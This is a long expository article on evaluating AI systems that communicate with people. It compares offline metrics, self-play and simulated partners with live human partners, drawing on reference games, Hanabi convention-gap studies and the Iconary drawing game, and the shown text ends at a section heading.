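# Testing AI communicators with live human partners

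## What is measured when an AI communicates with a person

Many AI systems have to communicate with people, for example by describing pictures, giving directions, drawing or answering questions. Researchers test this ability in three broad ways: they compare the system's messages with messages that people wrote earlier, let the system communicate with another AI, or pair it with a person and count how often the two succeed. The third is a live-partner evaluation, in which the person interacts with the AI in real time. An offline metric is a score that a program computes on recorded data, with nobody responding to the AI. The same system can do well on an offline metric and poorly in a live-partner evaluation, or vice versa.

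*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests people and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that can read images, on a matching task. One partner, the director, sees twelve pictures of baskets in a fixed order. The other, the matcher, sees the same twelve shuffled with a few extra ones and has to put the twelve in the director's order. The two can type back and forth as much as they like. The task is hard because individual baskets don't have names, so somebody has to invent a description. In one exchange between two copies of GPT-5.2, a basket was described as a "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles near the rim".

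Is that a good description? There are at least six ways to put a number on it:

- Overlap. Take what a person wrote about the same basket and count the words that the two descriptions share.
- Probability. Feed the person's description to the AI and compute how probable the AI found each word of it.
- Onlookers' ratings. Show the finished transcript to people who took no part and ask them to score it.
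- Success with an AI partner. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the AI or the AI partner it trained with. In cross-play, it is a different AI that it did not train with.
- Success with a simulated user, which is a language model with instructions to play the person. A human proxy does a similar job, but it is an agent trained on recorded human play.
- Success with a live person, who either finds the basket or doesn't.

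The list is ordered roughly from cheap to expensive. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) say that the best way to test a language model is inside the application it serves, but that quicker measures are used because this is expensive.

### Scores computed on recorded messages

Three offline metrics are common. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, takes the shares of a message's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human reference text, computes their geometric mean, and lowers the result if the message is shorter than the reference. F1 overlap is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the AI's words that occur in the human message and recall R is the share of the human's words that occur in the AI's message. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) used it to score chatbots. *N-Grams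 and Language Models* (Singh, 2024) defines perplexity as the Nth root of the inverse of the probability that a model assigns to a text of N words. Lower values are better.

Word-overlap metrics can give a low score to a description that works. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), a student described one of twelve abstract figures to a partner as "the person ice skating, with two arms". Suppose an AI calls the same figure "the skater reaching forward". A person would very probably find the figure, but the AI's four words share only "the" with the student's seven, because "skater" and "skating" count as different words. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/7, and F1 is 0.18. BLEU is zero because no two-word sequence matches.

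| Message | Words shared with the student's phrase | F1 | BLEU | Effect on a matcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the skater reaching forward | 1 of 4 | 0.18 | 0 | probably finds the figure |
| the person ice skating, with no arms | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.64 | looks for a figure without arms |

Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019), in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, collected descriptions of colour patches in sets of three. Some descriptions fitted only the target patch, some also fitted another patch, and some fitted only a wrong one. A useful score should rank them in that order. Choices by human listeners, who clicked on the patch they thought was meant, correlated with the intended quality at 0.70. The correlation was 0.58 for a listener model trained on earlier games and 0.36 for the best version of BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference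 descriptions. Each set of patches had about five human references, so a shortage of references can't fully explain BLEU's low correlation.

BLEU can still measure translation well. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) compared BLEU scores with human ratings of Chinese texts that three programs and two people had translated into English, and found a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of native English speakers. The source sentence fixes most of what a translation should say, whereas a director with a basket in front of them has far more freedom. A metric that rewards agreement with one person's wording penalises directors for using that freedom.

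Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a person's words, but not what message the model itself would have sent or whether anyone would have understood it. If a model gives each of the student's seven words a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words at every step.

These scores are still commonly used. *PsyAgent* (2026), which gives language models detailed personalities, reports all three on recorded chat. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, F1 rose from 0.160 to 0.163 with the new method, while BLEU stayed near 0.03 and perplexity near 27. I would not read much into a gain this small, because most sensible replies in open conversation share few words with the recorded one.

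### Onlookers, partners and win rates

People can judge an AI without talking to it. The survey *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) distinguishes observer evaluation, in which people read and score a transcript, from participant evaluation, in which they talk to the system themselves. Observers catch problems that a count of successes misses. Newman and colleagues concede that their listener-based score would rate "blue dark on click the" as highly as a grammatical sentence if the listener clicked on the dark blue patch. But an observer may understand less than a partner does. Zeng and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, in which people who overheard a matching task did worse at it than the matchers. Unlike the matchers, the overhearers could not ask questions when a description left them unsure.

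The usual measure of success is the win rate, the share of games in which the pair reaches the goal within a fixed limit of turns, guesses or time. Without a limit, a patient pair could win nearly every game by elimination. Some studies use finer measures. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) had people question an AI about a secret picture and counted how many guesses they then needed to find it. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports the average length of a model's descriptions alongside its success rate, since a description should be efficient as well as effective.

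A win rate also depends on the test items. In-domain items come from the same source as the training data, such as words that already appeared in training games. Out-of-domain items are chosen to differ from the training data. In the drawing game *Iconary* (Clark, Salvador and colleagues, 2021), for example, some test phrases contain words absent from every training game. A high in-domain win rate may depend heavily on the AI's memory of how people conveyed the same words in training games.

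### How partners come to need fewer words

The ice skater comes from an experiment that the basket task follows closely. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated two students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards showing tangrams, figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had them in a random order. The two talked until they thought the orders matched. The experimenters then shuffled both sets and the pair repeated the task, for six rounds in all. Eight pairs took part, and a session lasted about 25 minutes.

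The students' error rate was only 2%, so the more interesting measure is how much work the task took. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and by the end called it "the ice skater".

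Matchers contributed to this. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a director only proposes a description, and the reference is complete when both partners accept that the matcher has understood it. When one director said "the rabbit," the matcher replied with a drawn-out "uh." The director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down, and the matcher said okay. The share of placements completed by a simple proposal and acceptance, without any such repair, rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the sixth.

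The falling number of cards explains only part of why the descriptions got shorter. As a pair works through a round, fewer cards remain, so each needs less description. But descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each successive card in the first round and by only 0.4 in the sixth, although the number of remaining cards fell in the same way. By the sixth round, the partners had descriptions that worked almost regardless of which other cards were on the table. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier work by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could talk back.

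The partners had built up common ground, which is what two partners know they both know. "The ice skater" was enough in round six because each student knew that the other had accepted it. A stranger who walked in at that point could have relied only on the literal words. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) later used the same experiment to illustrate how accumulating common ground changes the way people refer to things.

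A convention is a shared way of reading a signal that goes beyond its literal content. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reserves the term for meanings that a whole community shares, and calls the temporary agreements of a single pair "conceptual pacts". Other studies call both conventions. The wider sense is more convenient when the partners include machines, because a machine's habits may come from training, the conversation, or both.

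### Success belongs to the pair

A win rate is defined only for an AI together with a partner, so it can change when the partners change even if the AI does not. Let W(a, b) be the win rate of an AI, a, with a partner, b. Self-play with a copy measures W(a, a), cross-play measures W(a, b) for some other AI, b, and a live-partner evaluation measures the average of W(a, h) over the people, h, whom the researchers recruited.

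The basket task shows how large the change can be. The figures below give the share of baskets placed correctly, with GPT-5.2 as director throughout.

| Matcher | Round 1 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| another copy of GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The last two rows are based on only one or two games each, which is too few to rank the matchers. But the director and the task were the same, so the drop from 92% to 25% in the opening round is hard to attribute to the director. Zeng and colleagues found that, with people as matchers, GPT-5.2 started at 85% and then lost about 15 percentage points per round. Two people working together started at 80% and finished above 90%.

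A pair can score low on a task even if neither partner is bad at it. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) ran a tangram game with GPT-5 in which the partners took turns as director and saw after every figure whether they had matched it. Pairs of people were right 93% of the time by the last of five blocks, and pairs of GPT-5 copies reached 99% by the fourth. Mixed pairs reached about 70%. People mostly described the figures by analogy, as a dancer or a skater, while GPT-5 tended to list their geometric parts. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions is a property of the pair.

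AI pairs improved with practice in the tangram experiment but got worse in the basket experiment. The experiments used different models and prompts, but their different rules may matter as much. The tangram players learned the right answer after every figure, whereas the basket players saw a score only after going through twelve baskets in order. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.2 sometimes lost its place in the sequence in later rounds. Some of the apparent communication failures may therefore be errors in tracking the sequence.

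## Why scores obtained without a person can mislead

Write J(a, h) for the expected success of an AI agent, a, with a human partner, h. It extends the win rate W(a, h) to tasks in which success is a share of baskets or a number of points. Live-partner evaluations estimate J(a, h) directly. Cheaper evaluations replace it with one of three other quantities:

- the agent's score on records of two people communicating, where the agent supplies the next message and a program compares it with what the person wrote
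- J(a, a), the agent's success in self-play
- J(a, s), its success with a simulated partner, s, which may be a simulated user or a human proxy.

All three stand-ins can rank agents in the wrong order, which matters because researchers often want these scores to choose between agents. A stand-in that is off by 20 points would still be useful for that purpose if it ranked the agents correctly.

### Records contain only what happened between people

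Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, call an evaluation static if the conversation histories are fixed in advance, and interactive if the agent's reply affects what it sees next. By this definition, scoring on records is static. *ToolCritic* (2025) uses a typical set-up for dialogues in which a language model has to call software tools. Before each reply, the model receives the recorded conversation so far, with the recorded assistant's messages in place of its own. The paper describes live conversations with users as ideal but too costly and complex to be practical.

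Suppose an AI director in the basket task skips the fourth basket. In a live game, every later description is then one place off, unless the matcher notices. When the AI is tested on the record of a human game, the program marks only one description out of twelve as wrong, shows the AI what the human director wrote about the fourth basket, and asks for the fifth. We also can't learn from the record whether a person would have asked "didn't we miss one?", or what the AI would have answered, because the human director never skipped that basket.

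The difference can be large even for an agent that rarely errs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a program that learns to imitate an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches. Over T steps on its own, the program can make as many as T²ε mistakes, because one mistake may lead to situations that the expert never reached. The paper cites an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With only two symbols, a slip can make all later outputs wrong until a second slip corrects them. If ε = 0.02 and T = 10, the program averages 0.2 mistakes when it always sees the correct previous item, and 0.98 when it sees its own.

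*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests language models in conversations where each model wrote all the earlier replies itself and in conversations with a fixed history, where the earlier turns came from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. On one of the three kinds of task compared, models usually did better with the fixed history, and they also did better when the history contained only the user's turns. Both results suggest that the models' own earlier replies caused the trouble. On another kind of task, removing the assistant's turns often hurt performance, especially for mid-tier models, apparently because those turns served as a memory aid. A model's score on a fixed history therefore depends partly on who wrote that history.

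Records can also make an agent look worse than it is. Most first-round descriptions in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment needed further work, even though both partners were human. An AI that gives mediocre first descriptions but answers questions well could score badly on records even if it does fine with people.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner act, collect the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each. For an AI that communicates with people, this means involving people again.

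### Perfect self-play with a private code

The trouble with J(a, a) is easiest to see in a signalling game. A sender sees one of k equally likely states and sends one of k messages. The receiver sees only the message and has to name the state. The messages have no meaning beforehand, so the players need a code that assigns a different message to each state. There are k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 such codes. An agent that plays both roles succeeds every time with any of them.

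A sender may instead be paired with a receiver who learned a different code. With three states, the sender may use A for red, B for green and C for blue, while the receiver reads A as red, B as blue and C as green. They succeed only when the state is red. In general, if there are k states and k messages and the two codes are independent and random, the receiver reads any given message correctly with probability 1/k. The average success rate is therefore 1/k, the same as if the receiver ignored the message and guessed. With five states, there are 120 possible codes and the average success rate is 20%. For any given sender, 44 of the 120 possible receivers would get every state wrong.

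Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, trained small neural networks on a communication game with five goals, some more common than others, and 17 messages, many of which carried the same penalty for sending. Agents trained by self-play gave the right goal a probability of 0.95 with their training partner and 0.24 with a new one. A receiver paired with a new sender would have done better to ignore the messages and always name the most common goal, which would have scored 0.44.

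Self-play scores can also be higher for the wrong agent. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong guess loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself. Agents trained by self-play use the light and score 10 with their own partner. Some learn to use "on" for dog and others for cat, so with separately trained partners they score 10 about half of the time and −10 otherwise, which averages roughly zero. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the barrier and score 5 whether or not they trained with their partner. J(a, a) is therefore higher for the self-play agents, even though the off-belief agents are better partners for a stranger.

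People and language models share a language, which determines most of what "tall open basket" means, so they don't draw their codes at random. The 1/k figure applies when nothing is shared. The game is a better model of the choices that language leaves open, such as whether to describe a tangram as a dancer or by its triangles, where people and GPT-5 tended to differ.

### How far a simulated partner can be trusted

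A simulated partner, s, partly avoids both problems, because it responds to the agent and isn't a copy of it. How close J(a, s) is to J(a, h) depends on how closely s imitates the person. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that s and h give to the same set of possible replies. Suppose this distance is at most e at each of the partner's T turns, whatever was said before.

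Imagine that the agent has the same conversation twice, once with h and once with s, with the same test item and the same random choices on the agent's side. If two distributions are within e of each other, it is possible to draw one reply from each in such a way that the replies differ with probability at most e. So the two conversations stay identical through the partner's first turn with probability at least 1 − e. As long as they are identical, the agent sends the same next message in both, and at the next turn the replies again differ with probability at most e. Adding up the T turns, the conversations come apart at some point with probability at most Te. If they never come apart, they have the same outcome. With success measured from 0 to 1, this gives

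|J(a, h) − J(a, s)| ≤ Te.

For ten turns and e = 0.02, the success rate with the simulator can differ from the rate with the person by up to 20 percentage points. This bound is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states both for whole sequences of events and step by step.

A slightly tighter bound is possible, because a simulated conversation that has already diverged from the real one can't diverge again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tracks the share of probability on which the real process and the model still agree, which is at least (1 − e)^T after T steps. In the example, this lowers the maximum error from 20 points to 18.3.

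Comparisons between agents are less reliable, because the simulator may overstate one agent's success rate and understate the other's. The agent that leads with the simulator is certain to lead with people only if the gap exceeds 2Te, which is 40 points here. If one agent succeeds 70% of the time with the simulator and another 55%, their true rates could be 50% and 75%, respectively. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

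These are worst cases. Lobel and Parr show that their bound is exact by constructing a process that earns rewards forever and a model of it that has a small chance at every step of its rewards dropping to zero permanently. The equivalent in conversation would be a simulated user who has a 2% chance at each turn of a misunderstanding that no real person would have and that the conversation can't recover from. In practice, partners often repair misunderstandings, and many differences between replies don't affect the outcome. A simulated user who is too patient may also raise both agents' scores by similar amounts, leaving the difference between them nearly unchanged.

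But the assumption behind the bound is demanding too, because the limit e has to hold in the conversations that this particular agent produces. A simulator fitted to human-human records may imitate people closely in familiar situations but poorly after a mistake that only an AI would make, so an e measured on the records can be too small. The value also depends on what counts as a different reply. Two people rarely phrase a long answer identically, so if every difference in wording counts, e is close to 1 and the bound is useless. A researcher can group replies by meaning, but then the derivation works only if the agent responds the same way to every reply in a group.

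Better mathematics won't improve the bound much, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result as a reason to work on how simulators learn instead. Measuring e for a given simulated user requires real people.

### Hints in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi shows what private codes look like in a richer task. Players work as a team to build a stack from 1 to 5 in every colour. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards.

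On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Play a card. If it is the next one for its colour, it goes on the stack. Otherwise the team discards it and loses one of three lives.
- Discard a card, which recovers a hint token.
- Spend one of eight hint tokens to name a colour or a number and point out every card in the partner's hand that matches.

The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the standard rules, it drops to zero if the team loses its third life.

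If Alice points at one of Bob's cards and says "green", Bob knows that the card is green. Hu and colleagues (2021) call this grounded information, because the rules guarantee it. If the two have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, Bob also knows that he can play it. That second meaning is a convention, which a newcomer could not learn from the rules.

Self-play readily produces conventions that only the training partners share. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with SAD, then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. In one badly matched pair, an agent named a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction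 to play the second card. Hu, Lerer and colleagues regard cross-play as an easy first check on an agent meant for people, because an agent that can't work with others trained by the same method is unlikely to work with anyone else.

### The convention gap

A low cross-play score suggests that an agent relies on conventions, but not how much people rely on theirs. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, look for signs of this in individual plays. For each card that someone plays, they compute the probability that it will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards that the player can see. They then compare the average of these probabilities with how often the plays did fail:

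convention gap = (average literal failure probability) − (observed failure rate).

In their worked example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and that its number is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The player can see one copy each of red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The hints give no information about the player's other cards, so the player only needs to count the copies still out of sight.

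| Possible card | Unseen copies | Fits a stack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red 2 | 1 | yes |
| red 3 | 1 | no |
| red 4 | 1 | no |
| red 5 | 1 | no |
| blue 2 | 1 | no |
| blue 3 | 0 | no |
| blue 4 | 2 | yes |
| blue 5 | 1 | no |

Five of the eight unseen copies would fail, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in positions like this one failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 points. The natural explanation would be that the partner pointed at the card because it was playable and the player understood this.

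When should the gap be zero? Fukushima and colleagues prove that the population gap, the value that the measured gap approaches over many games, is zero under three conditions:

1. The shuffle is fair, so every order of the deck is equally likely.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal result, such as which cards a hint points out.
3. The player whose plays count acts only on what the game has shown, with no information from outside it.

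Under these conditions, the observed actions are equally likely for every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the record of the game. The partner's choices then give no reason to favour one arrangement over another, so the literal probability is the true one. A partner who picks one of the other player's cards at random and names its colour or number meets the second condition, but one who prefers to point at playable cards violates it. In about two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the measured gap was −0.01 points.

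They then applied the measure to 425 public games between people, to about 2,000 games that people had played with one of three AIs in an earlier study, and to 4,900 simulated games among seven simple rule-based programs.

| Whose plays | Literal failure probability | Observed failure rate | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| people with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| people with AIs | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
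| AIs with AIs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

In games between people, 15.6% of plays would have failed if players had always picked the card that looked safest by the literal count. That is about three times as many as actually failed, so the players were not simply choosing safe cards.

People's success also depended on which AI gave the hints. Outer, one of the three, gave informative hints without considering what the person would do next. The other two, Intentional and Full, chose hints to prompt particular actions. The literal risk of the cards people played was similar with all three, at 38% to 41%, but the gap was +6.2 points with Outer, +20.2 with Intentional and +24.1 with Full. The difference between Outer and the other two also appeared in comparisons of the same participants' games with different AIs.

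The most striking result came from plays of cards that no hint had pointed to. In games between people, the literal count predicted that 68.5% of these plays would fail, but only 22.3% did. In games with AIs, it predicted that 72.2% would fail, and 84.3% did. People may have seen meaning in an AI's silence or timing where there was none.

The comparison across the three settings needs care. The human pairs came from an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so they probably used more conventions than casual players do. In the games with AIs, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays, although the gap is still +14.6 points if every participant counts equally. In the AI pairs, 81.7% of plays were of cards that couldn't fail, for which the gap is zero by definition, so the −0.6 mainly reflects how cautious these programs were. Learned agents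 can have a large gap even with other AIs.

### Agents that learn conventions level by level

With Off-Belief Learning, the method that removed the barrier in the pet game, researchers can test this on agents that use conventions to increasing degrees. An ordinary self-play agent learns what its partner's actions mean from the partner it trains with. A level 1 agent in Off-Belief Learning interprets all past actions as if a player acting at random had taken them, so a hint that a card is green tells it practically nothing except that the card is green. The agent still expects sensible play in the future, so it learns to give useful hints. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, so it can infer that a partner who points at a card probably has a reason. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that, for a given starting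 policy, the exact version of the method always arrives at the same result, so separately trained agents should be compatible.

The table combines their Hanabi scores, out of 25, with the gaps that Fukushima and colleagues measured in self-play. The human proxy is an agent that Hu and colleagues trained on games from an online platform.

| Level | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Score with human proxy | Convention gap (points) |
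| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | +1.6 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | +12.4 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | +16.9 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | +19.9 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | not reported | +21.7 |

The gap between literal risk and failure rate widens at every level. Agents at higher levels play cards with a greater literal risk (24.1% at level 5, against 7.8% at level 1) but fail less often (2.4%, against 6.3%). One would expect this if the gap picks up conventions, although the theory of Off-Belief Learning doesn't predict it.

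The scores also show that self-play can reveal little about how well agents will do with other partners. Agents trained with Other-Play, the 2020 method for discouraging arbitrary codes, scored 24.14 in self-play, practically the same as level 4. With the human proxy, which is still only a simulated partner, they scored 8.55, about half as much as level 4.

### What the gap leaves open

Fukushima and colleagues caution that the gap does not measure how much the partners conveyed or how well they cooperate. If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero population gap shows that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. It doesn't show that the two shared a convention, because a partner who just points at playable cards also produces a gap. When the AI called Full played its own cards with people, its gap was +16.9 points and it failed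 15.4% of the time. Outer almost never failed, and its gap was zero because it played almost only cards known to be safe.

A gap near zero can also come from errors that cancel out. In games with a level 5 partner, a level 1 agent had an overall gap of +0.1 points. Its gap was −19.5 on cards that no hint had pointed to, but small positive gaps on its other plays, which were far more frequent, offset this.

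*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), a follow-up study, separates the gap from skill more clearly. It found a gap of +27.6 points in a second collection of human games from the same platform. Level 5 agents score higher on average than the people in the first collection (24.16 points against 18.52) but have a smaller gap. Much of the difference between people and agents comes from a rare kind of play, in which a player responds to a hint about one card by playing another. When the hint named a colour, such plays had a gap of +61.3 points among the people in the first collection and +13.7 among level 5 agents, which also made them far less often. No level of Off-Belief Learning came close to the human figure.

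## A drawing game played on familiar and unfamiliar words

Iconary is a cooperative game based on Pictionary in which one player draws a phrase and the other tries to guess it. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put the game online in February 2019 with an AI teammate called AllenAI. According to GamesBeat's *Allen Institute debuts AI that plays Pictionary-style games to learn ‘common sense’*, AllenAI had played 100,000 rounds with people by then. Two years later, Clark and colleagues built new AI players and tested them with human partners under controlled conditions. They also scored the same models on recorded games, so we can check how far an offline metric agrees with a live-partner evaluation. That comparison is still useful, although the models are long out of date.

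### How a game goes

The drawer sees a short phrase, such as "meteor destroying an observatory", and arranges icons from a set of 1,205 on a canvas. The drawer can resize, rotate and flip them. The guesser sees the drawing and the phrase, with a blank for every word except common ones such as "an". After each guess, the program marks the correct words. A guesser who runs out of ideas can hand the turn back, and the drawer then revises the drawing. The game ends when the guesser has the whole phrase or when four minutes are up.

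Most words have no icon of their own, so players have to improvise. For example, they may draw a textbook as a school bus and a book, or "turning off" as a lit lamp and an unlit one. In one game, an AI drawer had to convey "origami", a word that appeared in none of its training games. It used a sushi icon, presumably to suggest Japan, and an icon for turning. When its human partner guessed "folds", it added a paper icon.

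Icons remove the need for drawing skill, and they also made the game practical for the AI of the time. Tech Xplore (2019) reported that real human drawings had confused AllenAI, so in the public version a player's sketch only pulled up a menu of symbols to choose from.

### Training games and new words

The training data consist of 56,000 games between two people. Crowdworkers wrote the phrases from summaries of photographs. Each summary named an action and some of the people, places or objects involved. The phrases average 5.4 words and together use only 250 verbs and about 2,000 other content words. The in-domain test phrases came from the same source, so they were new combinations of mostly familiar words.

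For the out-of-domain test, Clark and colleagues looked for new words, because holding back all phrases with certain words would have shrunk an already small training vocabulary. They compiled 660 verbs and about 4,600 nouns that a player could plausibly draw and that appeared in none of the original phrases. Annotators then took phrases from the in-domain test set and swapped in a new verb or noun, helped by a program that suggested new words with related meanings. They had to keep at least one original content word and change as little else as possible. This produced 2,800 phrases with 1,300 new words, including "diploma", "swerving" and "gunpowder".

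The out-of-domain phrases are also harder for people. Human pairs won 76.8% of games on the in-domain test set and 54.1% on the out-of-domain one, even though Clark and colleagues kept only out-of-domain games by players with at least 15 practice games. About two thirds of the out-of-domain games needed a second drawing, compared with one third of the in-domain games. Adults know what a diploma is, so the new words are probably harder for people because they are harder to draw. An AI may therefore do worse on them partly because they are hard to draw, and not only because they are new.

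### New to the game, but not to the model

Clark and colleagues' two main AI players, TGuesser and TDrawer, both use T5, a language model that Google had trained on a large collection of web text. A program turns the drawing into a list of icon names from left to right, with rough sizes. For the meteor phrase, the list is "huge comet, 2 smoke, telescope, huge dome". TGuesser receives this list instead of the picture, along with the incomplete phrase, and fills in the blanks. TDrawer reads the phrase and produces each icon's code, position, size and rotation, and whether to flip it.

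T5 had almost certainly met words like "diploma" and "astronaut" many times. In Iconary, then, "out-of-domain" means new to the game but not new to the model, and the design of TGuesser relies on this. A model trained on the games tends to guess words from the games, even if they don't fit the drawing. Clark and colleagues countered this in four ways:

- They raised the probability of word pieces that never occurred in the training games.
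- They set the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, the format in which T5 had originally learned.
- They trained on the games only once, so that T5 would forget less of what it knew.
- They left T5's internal representations of word pieces unchanged.

The first of these adds 2 to the log probability of a new word piece, which multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4. If TGuesser gives a familiar piece a probability of 50% and a new one 10%, the boost raises the new piece's weight to 0.74, above the familiar piece's 0.50. As a result, TGuesser will sometimes choose a new word when a familiar one is right. In a smaller version of the model, removing the boost raised the offline win rate on in-domain phrases from 79% to 83% but lowered it on out-of-domain phrases from 32% to 26%.

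Guessing unfamiliar words depended heavily on T5's pretraining. In the offline test, a guesser without a pretrained language model won 79.9% of in-domain games but no out-of-domain games. It had learned to produce words only from the games, and its output became incoherent when Clark and colleagues raised the probability of new words.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) examines other tasks, which test whether models can recombine familiar elements in new ways. When the researchers replaced certain words with ones absent from the pretraining data, the scores of pretrained models dropped sharply, but the scores of models without pretraining did not. Pretrained models' apparent ability to handle new words may therefore come partly from pretraining data that contained those words.

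A word's absence from a model's task training can matter even if the model knows the word well. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) trained a pretrained model to detect whether a verb is used metaphorically. Its F1 score was 0.817 for verbs that occurred in this training and 0.672 for verbs that did not, where random answers would score 0.5. Among the verbs left out of this training, the model did no better on those that were common in its pretraining data.

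Iconary's out-of-domain test similarly measures whether a model can use a word it knows in a game when it has never seen anyone draw that word. The test may not measure this for current models, because Clark and colleagues released their games in 2021, and a model trained on web data since then may have seen them.

### The live test

Clark and colleagues tested four models on the same 300 randomly chosen out-of-domain phrases. The guessers were TGuesser and TGuesser-IND, a version without the four adaptations for new words. The drawers were TDrawer and a Transformer drawer with no pretrained language model. The Transformer drawer did have ready-made word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together, which gave it some information about what new words meant.

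All four tests ran at the same time, and the researchers assigned players to models at random. This makes it unlikely that one model did better because its partners were more skilled. The players came from the crowd that had produced the recorded games and used the same interface as before. Nobody told them whether they were playing with a person or an AI. A second experiment repeated this procedure with 300 in-domain phrases.

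An AI takes its turns faster than a person, so it fits more guesses or drawings into four minutes, which complicates the comparison with people. Clark and colleagues therefore counted only wins within 20 guesses for guessers and four drawings for drawers, limits that fewer than 1% of games between people exceed. On out-of-domain phrases, TGuesser was 4.6 points behind the best human guessers, but it would have come within 1.0 points without the guess limit.

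The table gives the win rates within these limits. Top-quartile players are people whose win rate with other people was in the top quarter. Using them as the comparison group has its own difficulties.

| Role | Player | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesser | TGuesser | 96.0% | 62.9% |
| Guesser | TGuesser-IND | 97.7% | 54.0% |
| Guesser | average person | 75.9% | 53.8% |
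| Guesser | top-quartile person | not reported | 67.5% |
| Drawer | TDrawer | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| Drawer | Transformer drawer | 71.9% | 31.0% |
| Drawer | average person | 75.9% | 54.1% |
| Drawer | top-quartile person | not reported | 62.7% |

On out-of-domain phrases, people did 9 points better with TGuesser as their guesser than with an average person. As a drawer, the AI was 12 points worse than an average person and 21 points worse than a top-quartile one. This difference between the roles is plausible because a guesser gets several attempts and can use the word associations T5 has learned, whereas a drawer has to find a combination of icons that a person will understand.

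The two rows for the average person are nearly identical because they describe the same games, with a person in each role, and differ only in the cut-off. These games covered many more phrases than the 300 in the AI test, and 3,930 of the games used out-of-domain phrases. For in-domain phrases, the human and AI games came from different annotators, and Clark and colleagues warn against comparing those figures directly. TGuesser's 20-point in-domain lead is too large to dismiss, but I wouldn't rely on its exact size.

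A more lenient measure allows one missing word in phrases of three to five words and two in longer ones. By this measure, TDrawer's partners succeeded in 88.7% of in-domain games and human pairs in 89.3%. Most of TDrawer's shortfall on familiar words therefore came from games in which the guesser had nearly the whole phrase.

### Why games failed

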